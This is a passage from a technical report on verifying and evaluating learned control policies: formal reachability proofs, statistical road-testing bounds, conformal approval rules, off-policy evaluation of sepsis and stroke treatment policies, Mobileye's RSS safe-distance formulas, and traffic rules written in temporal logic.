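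| Spacecraft docking | 70 to 106 m away along each axis | 40 s | No full proof, though one tool succeeded with half the range of starting speeds |

Each tool took less than four seconds on the car. For the drone, one tool divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes, while another finished in 33 seconds. The proof for the cart covers less than 3 percent of the intended starting region, since 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026. Simulations suggest that the docking policy is safe, but after another year of work nobody has proved this for the full set.

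### Training policies that are easier to verify

A policy whose output changes sharply with small measurement errors leads to large reachable sets. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) penalise this sensitivity during training. At each step, their software takes all the states within a chosen error ε of the measured one, calculates a set that encloses the policy's possible actions, and penalises the width of that set. If the tank policy receives a reading of 0.5 cm with an error of up to 0.1 cm, its output lies between −1.6 and −1.4, and the penalty would push training towards a narrower range without losing too much reward.

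In tests with small networks, the trained policies remained verifiable for input errors up to nine times larger than standard policies did, and they were faster to check. The table gives verification times for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle.

| Verification tool | Standard policy | Set-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 4 s |
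| NNV | No proof | 1,903 s |

Wendl and colleagues also trained policies against simulated attacks that search for damaging measurement errors. These policies resisted the attacks they had trained on, but their provable worst-case performance was no better than that of standard policies. The version of set-based training that needs less computation still took nearly twice as long as standard training on the robot task, and its policies can be overcautious. A simulated drone, for example, took longer to reach its goal. Each finished policy still needs its own proof.

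### What a theorem covers

The car-following theorem applies to one set of equations for the two cars, the starting states in the table, and the next five seconds. It also assumes that the car in front receives one fixed braking command, so it does not cover a driver who brakes harder.

Whether a controller passes verification can depend on what is assumed about people. In another aircraft problem, the controller gives climb and descent advisories, and the pilot chooses an acceleration that complies. When the pilot was assumed to always choose the middle option, tools proved separation over ten steps for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet a second, but found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. When the pilot was assumed to always choose the option that brought the aircraft closer together, only the 19.5 case passed. Neither assumption covers the original specification, which requires safety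 under every possible sequence of choices.

Proving properties of policies that use camera images is difficult because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a pedestrian. *Robustness*, the property that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output, is easier to state. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that interest in this property grew after researchers found that even very accurate networks lack it. Robustness theorems usually cover a small region around one image. In one set of competition problems, the permitted camera movements include shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre. No tool proved any of 45 queries about traffic-sign classifiers, and the winner found 36 counterexamples.

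One workaround is to have a second network generate the images. For an aircraft taxiing by camera, the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the scene. The top tools proved 59 of 60 properties and disproved the other. The proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, so they may not cover glare or a dirty lens.

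Medicine has a similar gap. Engineers could prove that a network never orders more than 5 units of insulin for any glucose reading in a stated range. To prove that the patient's glucose then stays safe, they would also need equations that bound how that patient responds to food, illness and exercise. None of the 12 closed-loop problems involves a patient.

### Rare failures and the wrong object

The case for proof is strongest when failures are rare. If a policy fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1 percent chance of finding a failure, but a car or pump that makes millions of decisions may eventually encounter one. Targeted searches can miss failures too. In one set of 60 competition queries, designers hid counterexamples that are hard for standard search methods to find. A simple tool that relies on such a method found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The queries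 are artificial, and α,β-CROWN's own developers proposed them, but the results show that an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety.

Critics reply that a proof may cover a model that doesn't match the real system. One competition problem asks whether a controller keeps a drone stable, and two tools settled all 80 queries, 68 of them by proof. Those proofs represent the drone with a small neural network, trained to approximate the equations of a drone that moves in two dimensions. The result can also depend on how time is modelled. Three tools proved that a controller updating every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into its target range. A fourth tool modelled the controller as updating continuously and found a violation.

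The software can also differ from the mathematics because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. On 50 queries about a cruise controller, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so they must have disagreed with α,β-CROWN on at least one query. None of the tools lost points. The scoring rules allow such disagreements when a counterexample works only within a numerical tolerance of 0.0001.

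Some of these gaps can be narrowed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as ordinary code, rounding included, and provides 912 test programs with known answers. For physical models, Wendl and colleagues point to methods that widen a model until its reachable states include all the recorded measurements, but these methods cannot account for a fault or a driver's manoeuvre that the records lack.

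A formal proof adds little when a simple guard can already enforce a limit such as a maximum dose. It is more useful for properties that a cap cannot enforce, such as a pump's behaviour over the next hour. But proving such a property requires a model of the patient, and a predictive guard would depend on the same model. If that model is wrong, both the proof and the guard can fail.

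## Statistical evidence from tests and past records

Without a trustworthy model of the patient or the road, engineers can prove little about a policy, but they can run it many times and count violations. If 12 of 4,000 simulated trips end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 0.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.52 percent. The relative precision of this estimate depends mostly on the number of crashes, not the number of trips. Twelve crashes in 4 million trips would give a rate a thousand times lower with the same relative uncertainty. Because a very safe system rarely fails, measuring its failure rate precisely takes a very large number of trials.

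### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 300 patients use an insulin pump with a learned controller for a month and none has severe low blood sugar, the monthly risk could still be as high as 1 in 100.

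The numbers are much larger for road deaths. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from the US road-safety agency, gives a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of the year. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no deadlier than that, a company would need to drive 3/(1.02 × 10⁻⁸), or about 294 million, miles without a death. Half-year rates may be slightly lower than full-year rates. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, but NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 for the full year. At that rate, the company would need about 273 million miles without a death.

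In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

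The required distance is shortest when no deaths occur. After one death, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance from 294 million to about 465 million miles. Showing that a car is safer than the average driver takes far more miles. A car whose true death rate is 20 percent lower than the average driver's needs about 5.3 billion miles, with about 43 expected deaths, to have even a 50 percent chance of passing the test.

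These calculations assume that the policy and the driving conditions stay the same, so the count of miles may have to start again after a software update. Miles on dry motorways are also weak evidence of safety on icy streets. Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so a fleet's crash record gives a useful estimate of their rate much sooner.

### Testing that looks for trouble

Most simulated miles are uneventful, so engineers use software to search for the dangerous ones. The search program varies conditions outside the policy's control, such as other drivers' braking, sensor noise or a sticking valve, and is rewarded when the policy fails. This often works well for finding faults, but it does not measure how common they are. Finding 40 crashes in 1,000 trips does not imply a 4 percent crash rate, because the program chose those trips for their danger.

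*Importance sampling* corrects for that choice. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the policy crashes in one cut-in out of 100 and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash per million trips. An engineer sets the simulator to produce a cut-in on half of all trips and runs 10,000 of them. That gives about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ crashᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

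where crashᵢ is 1 if trip i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the real probability of the situation on that trip, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce as many crashes.

The estimate depends on p, which has to be measured on real roads. If cut-ins are twice as common as p implies, the crashes they cause are also twice as common as estimated. The estimate also leaves out any hazard that the test never generates, such as a mattress falling off a truck.

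Long trips create another problem. Other drivers make thousands of small choices on each trip, and a program that alters all of them has to multiply thousands of ratios together. A few trips then get enormous weights and dominate the result. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Haowei Sun and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that avoids this, called dense reinforcement learning. They trained simulated drivers to make an adversarial move only at critical moments and to drive naturally the rest of the time. During training, they removed the uneventful moments from the data so that the program learned only from the critical ones. They tested a real automated car on tracks with virtual traffic around it and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

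More recently, researchers have tried to use such tests to make deployment decisions. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) classes the 2023 method among those that discover failures but lack statistical guarantees for deployment. This is a little harsh, since an importance-sampling estimate comes with a confidence interval. But a plant operator cannot decide what to do with a borderline result from the interval alone.

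DEPLOY-RL looks for the combinations of stresses, such as sensor noise, delay and drift, at which a policy goes from passing to failing. After each simulated run, a statistical model predicts the policy's safety score for untested combinations. The next run tests a combination whose predicted score is uncertain and near the pass mark, and which has a good chance of occurring in service. The search needed an average of 152 runs per policy, compared with 185 for the next-best method and 280 to 320 for two others.

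### What makes a simulator credible

A simulator is credible for a particular use if it matches real measurements that its builders did not use to make it, under the conditions that matter for that use. Jang and colleagues checked their simulator of a paper mill against production records they had held back. They compared the spread of readings, how each reading depends on earlier ones, and the plant's response to a sudden change in a control setting.

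The response check is the most informative of the three for reinforcement learning. A simulator can reproduce years of ordinary readings and still mispredict what happens when a new policy opens a valve further than any operator did. The same problem affects driving simulators that replay recorded traffic. If the recorded car behind doesn't react when the policy brakes hard for no reason, the simulation may show a collision that a real driver would have avoided, or miss one that a real driver would have caused.

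Accelerated testing also concentrates on rare situations, which usually have the least real data. Predictions that match real results in ordinary driving are weak support for an estimate that depends almost entirely on emergencies. A stronger check is to predict the result of a difficult manoeuvre, perform it with a real car on a test track, and compare the two results.

Jang and colleagues say that their guarantees hold relative to the simulator. They recommend continuing to check the simulator's accuracy and running the policy on live data for a period without letting it control anything, as was done with the I-24 policy. Such a trial can reveal unfamiliar inputs or strange decisions, but not how the plant would have responded to those decisions.

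### Conformal certificates

A *conformal* method uses past cases to bound how often a new prediction will be badly wrong. Suppose an engineer has error scores for 99 policies and is about to test one more. If the 100 policies are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new policy has a 10 percent chance of having one of the ten highest scores. The new score will therefore exceed the 90th smallest of the 99 old scores at most 10 percent of the time. This holds however the scores are distributed.

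DEPLOY-RL applies the idea to decisions about whole policies. The operator first writes a "contract" describing the conditions the policy must handle, of which 70 percent are normal operation and 30 percent are stress. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 percent of simulated scenarios drawn from the contract. A neural network called the certifier takes the results of the boundary search as input and outputs a risk score p̂ between 0 and 1.

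For each of about 500 calibration policies, Jang and colleagues then calculate

s = max(0, y − p̂)

where y is 1 if the policy is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The score is high only when the certifier gave an unsafe policy a low risk. With 500 policies and a 10 percent error level, q is the 451st smallest score. The rule approves a new policy if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05 and rejects it if p̂ > 0.05. Otherwise it abstains, and a conventional controller stays in charge. If the certifier misses too many unsafe policies, q rises above 0.05 and the rule approves nothing.

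The theorem guarantees that the chance of a policy being both unsafe and approved is at most 10 percent. Even with this guarantee, if the rule approves only 20 of 100 policies, 10 of those 20 could be unsafe. Jang and colleagues describe proving guarantees for particular groups of policies as an open problem.

The simulated results were better than the guarantee. Averaged over two test cases, 4.4 percent of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative, and the rule gave a definite answer for 88.6 percent of policies. The unsafe share was 3.7 percent for the paper mill and 5.1 percent for Tennessee Eastman, a standard simulated chemical plant.

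Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. The calibration policies came from 18 training configurations, each repeated with about 28 random seeds. An engineer who trains hundreds of policies and submits the one that looks best breaks the assumption, because that policy may look best partly through a lucky error in its risk score. The contract can also be wrong. When conditions differed from it by 10 percent, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2 percent, and at 30 percent it reached 19.4 percent. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4 percent to 9.2 percent, but someone must notice the change and collect new data.

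### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

Hospitals rarely have a simulator of comparable quality, but they do have records. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records of decisions made by someone else. The basic method is importance sampling again, this time with weights for decisions:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ)/b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Gᵢ is the outcome for patient i, π is the new policy, and b is the clinicians' policy, meaning how often they chose each treatment in each state. If clinicians gave a dose a quarter of the time and the new policy would give it half the time, a patient who received it at two successive steps has a weight of 2 × 2 = 4.

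The product makes estimates less reliable for long treatments. If a fixed policy has a 50 percent chance of agreeing with the clinicians at each of ten steps, independently of the other steps, only about one record in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches it throughout, and every other record has a weight of zero. The hospital would then have about ten usable records from 10,000 patients. If two of those ten patients died, the estimated mortality would be 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 56 percent. With 80 percent agreement at each step, there would be more than 1,000 usable records.

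The *effective sample size* measures this loss when weights vary without being zero:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²

If one of 1,000 patients has a weight of 100 and the rest have weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 4. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found an effective sample size of 0.21 percent in a study of 44,894 stroke patients, or fewer than 100 people. The treatment had only two decision steps, but some drug combinations were 35 times as common as others. Rhee therefore ruled out importance sampling.

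Other estimators use more of the data. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four side by side, because each has different weaknesses. One divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. Another builds a model of how patients respond and runs the policy in it. *Fitted Q evaluation* trains a function Q to satisfy

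Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

for every recorded step, where r is the reward and s′ is the patient's next state. It can learn from single steps, so no record has to match the policy throughout. The price is that Q must be accurate for the treatment π(s′), even if clinicians hardly ever gave it in that state. *Doubly robust* methods start from Q and use the weights to correct its errors.

The program that learns a policy also estimates its value, but training inflates that estimate. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation. The choice of evaluation method can even determine whether a policy seems to work. *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records, in which random treatment sometimes scored better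 than learned policies.

When past records lack evidence about a treatment, no estimator can supply it. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) proposes reporting an interval in such cases. It also warns that benchmark scores, including its own, "are not clinical evidence".

### What the records leave out

All these estimators assume that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If the record omits such a factor, there is *hidden confounding*. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical readings, but half of them look grey and unwell, and nobody records this. The grey patients have a 40 percent risk of death and the others 10 percent. Doctors give a drug that has no effect to 80 percent of the grey patients and 20 percent of the others.

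Of the 500 treated patients, 170 (34 percent) die, compared with 80 (16 percent) of the 500 untreated patients. A policy of never giving the drug therefore has an estimated mortality of 16 percent, compared with 25 percent under the doctors' decisions. Following the policy would save nobody, even though these figures suggest a 36 percent reduction in mortality. Including more patients would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the estimate.

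Sepsis research probably has a similar problem. Much of it uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and according to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), clinicians probably acted on information that the database lacks. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, give the example of doctors withdrawing vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, when they move a dying patient to comfort care. A program trained on data that omits the reason can learn to withdraw vasopressors from very sick patients in general.

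Ren and Liao tested two treatment policies by raising a patient's recorded lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, and checking how the recommended vasopressor dose changed. One policy reduced the dose as lactate rose, which contradicts treatment guidelines. The other, designed to avoid this kind of error, responded consistently. According to Ren and Liao, fitted Q evaluation cannot detect the fault. When they applied both policies without retraining to records from a newer database, MIMIC-IV, the gap between the policies widened.

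Confounding can also enter through the reward. In Rhee's stroke study, the reward depended mainly on disability after three months, which largely reflects how severe the stroke was. Under fitted Q evaluation, the learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than the physicians on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). A standard sensitivity check suggested that only a very strong hidden factor could explain this advantage. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition on admission and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

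This adjustment may also remove some of a treatment's real benefit. Rhee estimates that it could remove up to about 27 percent of that benefit, but the advantage fell by 75 percent. When Rhee repeated the test using disability after one year as the outcome, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

### A 78 percent reduction in estimated mortality

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimate that their best policy for treating sepsis has a mortality of 1.38 percent, 78 percent lower than the 6.32 percent for clinicians.

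The study started with 18,923 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps. The state consists of 13 measurements and patient characteristics, and the action sets the amount of intravenous fluid and the vasopressor dose. The reward is higher when a standard score of organ failure is lower. A patient model built from these records predicts the next state by finding past cases with a similar state and treatment and using what happened next.

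They then trained the policy in this model using constrained policy optimisation, with two kinds of constraint. The medical constraints penalise low blood oxygen and low urine output. The other constraint, which they call a guardian, limits how often the policy reaches combinations of state and treatment that are rare in the records. The guardian applies during training and does not check doses at the bedside.

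The estimated mortality of 1.38 percent is the share of simulated patients who reached a "dead" state before the simulation ended. Each simulation began from the starting state of a real patient. The policy then chose each treatment, and a patient model of the same kind predicted each next state. No real patient received the policy's treatment.

The guardian improves on earlier designs. Policies trained in the patient model without it became so erratic that Yan and colleagues could not estimate mortality under them. The best policy with the guardian changed doses about as smoothly as clinicians do. It also cut simulated states with low oxygen by 49.8 percent and those with low urine output by 19.6 percent. The researchers compared eight methods, running each five times. They also proved that, under their assumptions, a policy that satisfies the constraints stays close to the recorded data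 with high probability.

However, the policy learned in the same kind of model that later scored it. The model used for scoring also drew on the complete dataset, including the records behind the training model. If both models wrongly predict that a certain dose helps, training will find that dose and the evaluation will reward it. The results are consistent with this problem:

| Policy | Trained in the patient model | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
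|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | No | 79% | 4.86% |
| CQL with guardian | No | 91% | 5.53% |
| TRPO with guardian | Yes | 57% | 2.32% |
| CPO with guardian | Yes | 55% | 1.38% |
| Clinicians | – | – | 6.32% |

The policies trained in the patient model have by far the lowest estimated mortality. They may have learned better treatment or learned to exploit the model's errors, and this evaluation cannot show which. Adding the guardian to CQL brought it closer to the clinicians but raised its estimated mortality.

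An importance-sampling estimate would be a useful independent check, but it would have too little data. Each simulated treatment has 20 steps. If a policy agreed with clinicians at 55 percent of steps, independently, the expected number of stays matching it throughout would be about 0.1 out of 18,923. In practice, agreement is not independent between steps, so the number could be higher, but it would probably still be small.

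The spread of about 0.5 percentage points across the five repeats does not cover errors that all the patient models share, such as hidden confounding. If the records include comfort-care patients, the model may learn that low vasopressor doses lead to death, and a policy that gives higher doses will seem to save people who were already dying. The proofs do not address this because they treat the recorded measurements as the patient's complete state. They also require a great deal of data, since one term in the error bound depends on h²⁸, where h is the width of the region that counts as similar. If h is halved, keeping that term the same takes 2²⁸ (about 268 million) times as many records.

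Yan and colleagues use the phrase "mortality estimates" in their abstract and describe the method as decision support, not a substitute for medical judgement. They acknowledge that the data come from one hospital system, that four-hour steps miss rapid changes, and that the policy does not account for antibiotics or ventilator settings.

An effect of this size would be easy to confirm in patients. If the true mortality rates were 6.32 and 1.38 percent, a randomised trial with about 235 patients in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

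## Safe distances and traffic rules as driving constraints

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate it gives for human drivers. A billion hours is 30 billion miles at 30 mph, so a small road test could not show that a car meets the target. The three researchers, who worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems to carmakers, instead proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formulas that defines the distances a car must keep and what it must do when a distance becomes too short.

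### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), and the front car brakes hard. In the worst case that RSS considers, the rear car is accelerating at that moment, takes its full response time to react, and then brakes no harder than its guaranteed minimum. The safe distance is

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B))

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it can rely on, and B is the hardest braking of the front car. The table uses ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

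| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| vᵣρ | Distance the rear car covers at its current speed before it brakes | 10 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance because it is accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) | Its braking distance from 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| v_f²/(2B) | The front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car more room | 25 m |

The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. If they start at the same speed and the front car brakes harder, this comparison is enough because the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

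If the engineer assumes that the rear car can always brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to 36.75 m and the safe distance to 22 m, which shortens the gap from two seconds to about one. The proof is equally valid for both values. But if a car keeps 22 m and its worn tyres allow only 4 m/s², it will hit the stopped front car at about 12 m/s. Assuming a response time of 1 second raises the original 40 m to 56.5 m. If the front car's braking has no limit, so that it could stop instantly, the distance is 65 m.

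When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. The situation starts safe, the proper response prevents a collision whenever it becomes unsafe, and the car may not set off again until the gap is safe. A car surrounded by others calculates a limit for each and follows the strictest, which takes little computation.

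RSS can serve as a guard around any driving policy. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) places it in the Simplex design, where the trusted controller carries out the proper response. Mobileye's 2017 design also combined RSS with reinforcement learning. The policy chose among about 10,000 manoeuvres, such as "overtake that car on the left", and RSS limited the resulting commands. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues preferred manoeuvres to raw steering commands because a program learns very slowly when its choices barely affect the reward, as when it starts a lane change a tenth of a second later.

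### What the theorem promises

The following distance formalises the first of five RSS rules, which is not to hit anyone from behind. The others are not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as given rather than taken, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid an accident if possible without causing another. For cutting in, RSS defines a safe sideways distance in the same way, by assuming that two cars drift towards each other for the response time and then correct. A situation counts as dangerous only if both the lengthwise and sideways distances are too short, because cars in neighbouring lanes are often safely side by side.

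Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users follow these rules, no collisions can occur. The proof requires that every driver measures the situation correctly, nobody exceeds the assumed limits on acceleration, braking and response time, and every vehicle can carry out its response. A later Mobileye paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), describes the result as eliminating accidents caused by decision-making, which excludes accidents caused by a burst tyre or a blind sensor.

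The common short version of the claim, "a car that follows RSS never causes an accident", is true largely by definition, because RSS holds road users responsible only if they failed to make the proper response. The theorem that no collisions occur if everyone obeys the rules is a substantive result about how vehicles move, but its assumption fails on real roads, where some drivers are drunk or brake late.

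### Assumed values, sensor errors and blame

One objection is that no single set of assumed values suits every road. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated safe distances for one car following another at 25 m/s under different braking conditions. The distance is about 40 m if both cars have good brakes on a good road, but about 695 m if only the rear car is on ice. A fixed distance of 40 m would therefore be too short on ice, while keeping 695 m at all times would make the car useless in normal traffic.

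They also found collisions that the formula misses. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² but the front car only at 4, with the other values as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car needs 38 m to stop and the front car needs 50 m. But the gap shrinks by about 1.9 m before the rear car's better brakes take effect, so the cars would collide if they started closer together than that. Koopman and colleagues added a condition that covers this case. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the study and employed one of its authors, so the correction came from within the project.

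Mobileye proposes that regulators set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the *operating domain*, the conditions in which the car is meant to work, into many small regions, such as "flat dry motorway" and "hill with possible ice". Engineers can then prove that a distance is safe for each region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right region. This is an improvement because engineers can test each region on a track. But the car still has to account for possible ice before it needs to brake on it, for example by switching regions as it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

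The second objection is that sensors make errors. If the front car is doing 18 m/s and the sensors measure 20, the calculated safe distance is nearly 5 m too short. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that only errors that affect compliance with the safety model should count, so failing to see an object 50 m from the road doesn't matter. This leaves fewer errors to deal with, but it doesn't prevent those that do affect compliance, such as the speed error above.

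Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also propose three separately built sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each makes a given kind of dangerous mistake with probability p per hour, the chance that the vote is wrong in either direction is at most 6cp², where c measures how strongly the systems' errors are correlated. With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, meaning no correlation, this bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target of 10⁻⁹. With c = 100, it is 60 times the target. They suggest testing each system on the order of 100,000 hours of data, in which each would make only about one such mistake. That is far too little data to measure how often two systems fail together, so the claim that the vote meets the target depends mainly on engineering arguments, such as the different weaknesses of radar and cameras.

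The third objection is that a car can avoid blame without avoiding harm. A car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop. Suppose it is 30 m behind another car, which swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. Even if the following car brakes instantly, it hits the stationary vehicle at about 17 m/s. RSS allows the following car to assume that the car ahead will keep a safe distance from any obstacle, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that there may be nobody clearly responsible for such a crash. Similarly, a car with a green light may drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible.

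They reply that a car that guarded against every possibility could never leave the parking lot, and that their fifth rule requires a car to swerve or brake for other people's mistakes when it safely can. This is a fair defence of making some assumptions, but it doesn't show how many people a car that follows RSS would injure. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) also require that a self-driving system fail no more often than human drivers, and that its maker eliminate unreasonable risks and disclose which risks it considers unreasonable. In 2017 they had called attempts to guarantee safety through mileage statistics "naive at best".

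RSS can also make a car slow or uncomfortable. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) suggests adapting the rules to local driving cultures and accepting a swerve as a proper response, which shortens the distance a car must keep. In Driving Vision News' *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025), a Mobileye product director says the company's hands-free system, SuperVision, uses RSS.

### Turning traffic law into logic

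Traffic law contains many duties besides keeping a safe distance. Researchers have translated parts of it into temporal logic, whose operators include "always" (G) and "eventually" (F), as described earlier. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes translations of motorway rules from German law and the Vienna Convention, an international road-traffic treaty, and later work on right of way at city junctions. Most projects start with a small part of the law because translating all of it is laborious.

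*Signal temporal logic* adds measured quantities and time limits. The following rule could be written as

G(gap − d ≥ 0)

where d is the safe distance. If another car cuts in, the gap becomes too short through no fault of the car behind, so the engineer needs an exception, such as

G(cut-in → F₍₀,₃₎(gap − d ≥ 0))

where the subscript gives the time window, here 3 seconds to restore the distance.

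The logic also measures how well a car obeys a rule, which is called *robustness*. For an "always" rule, robustness is the smallest margin over the whole drive. If the required gap d is 40 m and the actual gap goes from 45 to 42 to 38 m, the margins are 5, 2 and −2 m, so the robustness is −2 m and the car has broken the rule by 2 m. Planning software can use this number to compare routes, whereas a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which violation is worse.

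Legal language is often vaguer than a formula, so an engineer may have to choose a number for what the law calls a "sufficient" distance. Manas and colleagues describe one project in which legal experts check that such choices reflect the law's intent. Without that check, a car could be proven to obey the formula even though a court would read the law differently. Many rules also have exceptions, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) covers *defeasible deontic logic*, which represents duties and permissions that a stronger rule can override.

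### When rules conflict

A car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle may have to choose between crossing a lane marking and waiting indefinitely. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, handle such conflicts by ranking the rules. The planner first compares how badly each route breaks the most important rule, and compares them on the next rule only if they tie.

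Strict rankings are slow to compute with many rules, so Halder and colleagues round each violation to one of a few levels and combine the levels into a single score. Suppose the rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane, and each has levels from 0 to 3. The score is 16 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. If a vehicle is blocking the way, waiting behind it scores 4 × 3 = 12. Crossing the lane marking to pass it scores 2 if the lane violation is at level 2. Squeezing past within the lane and scraping the vehicle scores at least 16. The planner chooses the lowest score, so it crosses the marking.

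This method resembles the weighted penalties criticised earlier, except that the two lower rules together can add at most 15 points, so no amount of delay or lane-crossing can justify even the mildest collision. Ordinary weights have no such cap, and Halder and colleagues note that suitable weights depend heavily on the situation. However, rounding makes two violations within the same level count as equal. They tested the method only in numerical experiments.

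Someone still has to decide the ranking. Avoiding a collision obviously outranks staying in lane, but whether finishing a journey outranks not crossing a solid line is a legal question. If the developer publishes the ranking, a regulator can at least see how the developer answered it. Some researchers use *rulebooks*, which can leave certain rules unranked. This avoids arbitrary choices, but the planner may find several routes that it cannot compare using the rulebook.

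### Waymo's training loop and its "hard backstop"

In December 2025, Waymo described two training loops. In the inner loop, the driving policy learns in a simulator by reinforcement from a *critic*, a learned model that grades driving. In the outer loop, the critic searches records of real driverless trips for poor decisions. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the policy on them and uses the critic to test the corrected policy in simulation. The company releases the new version only after a separate safety review. Large models do the initial learning, and smaller models that copy them run in the car.

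The guard mentioned earlier is a separate layer in the car that checks every path the policy proposes. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called this layer "AI-based" and a "hard backstop". The layer uses techniques from reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

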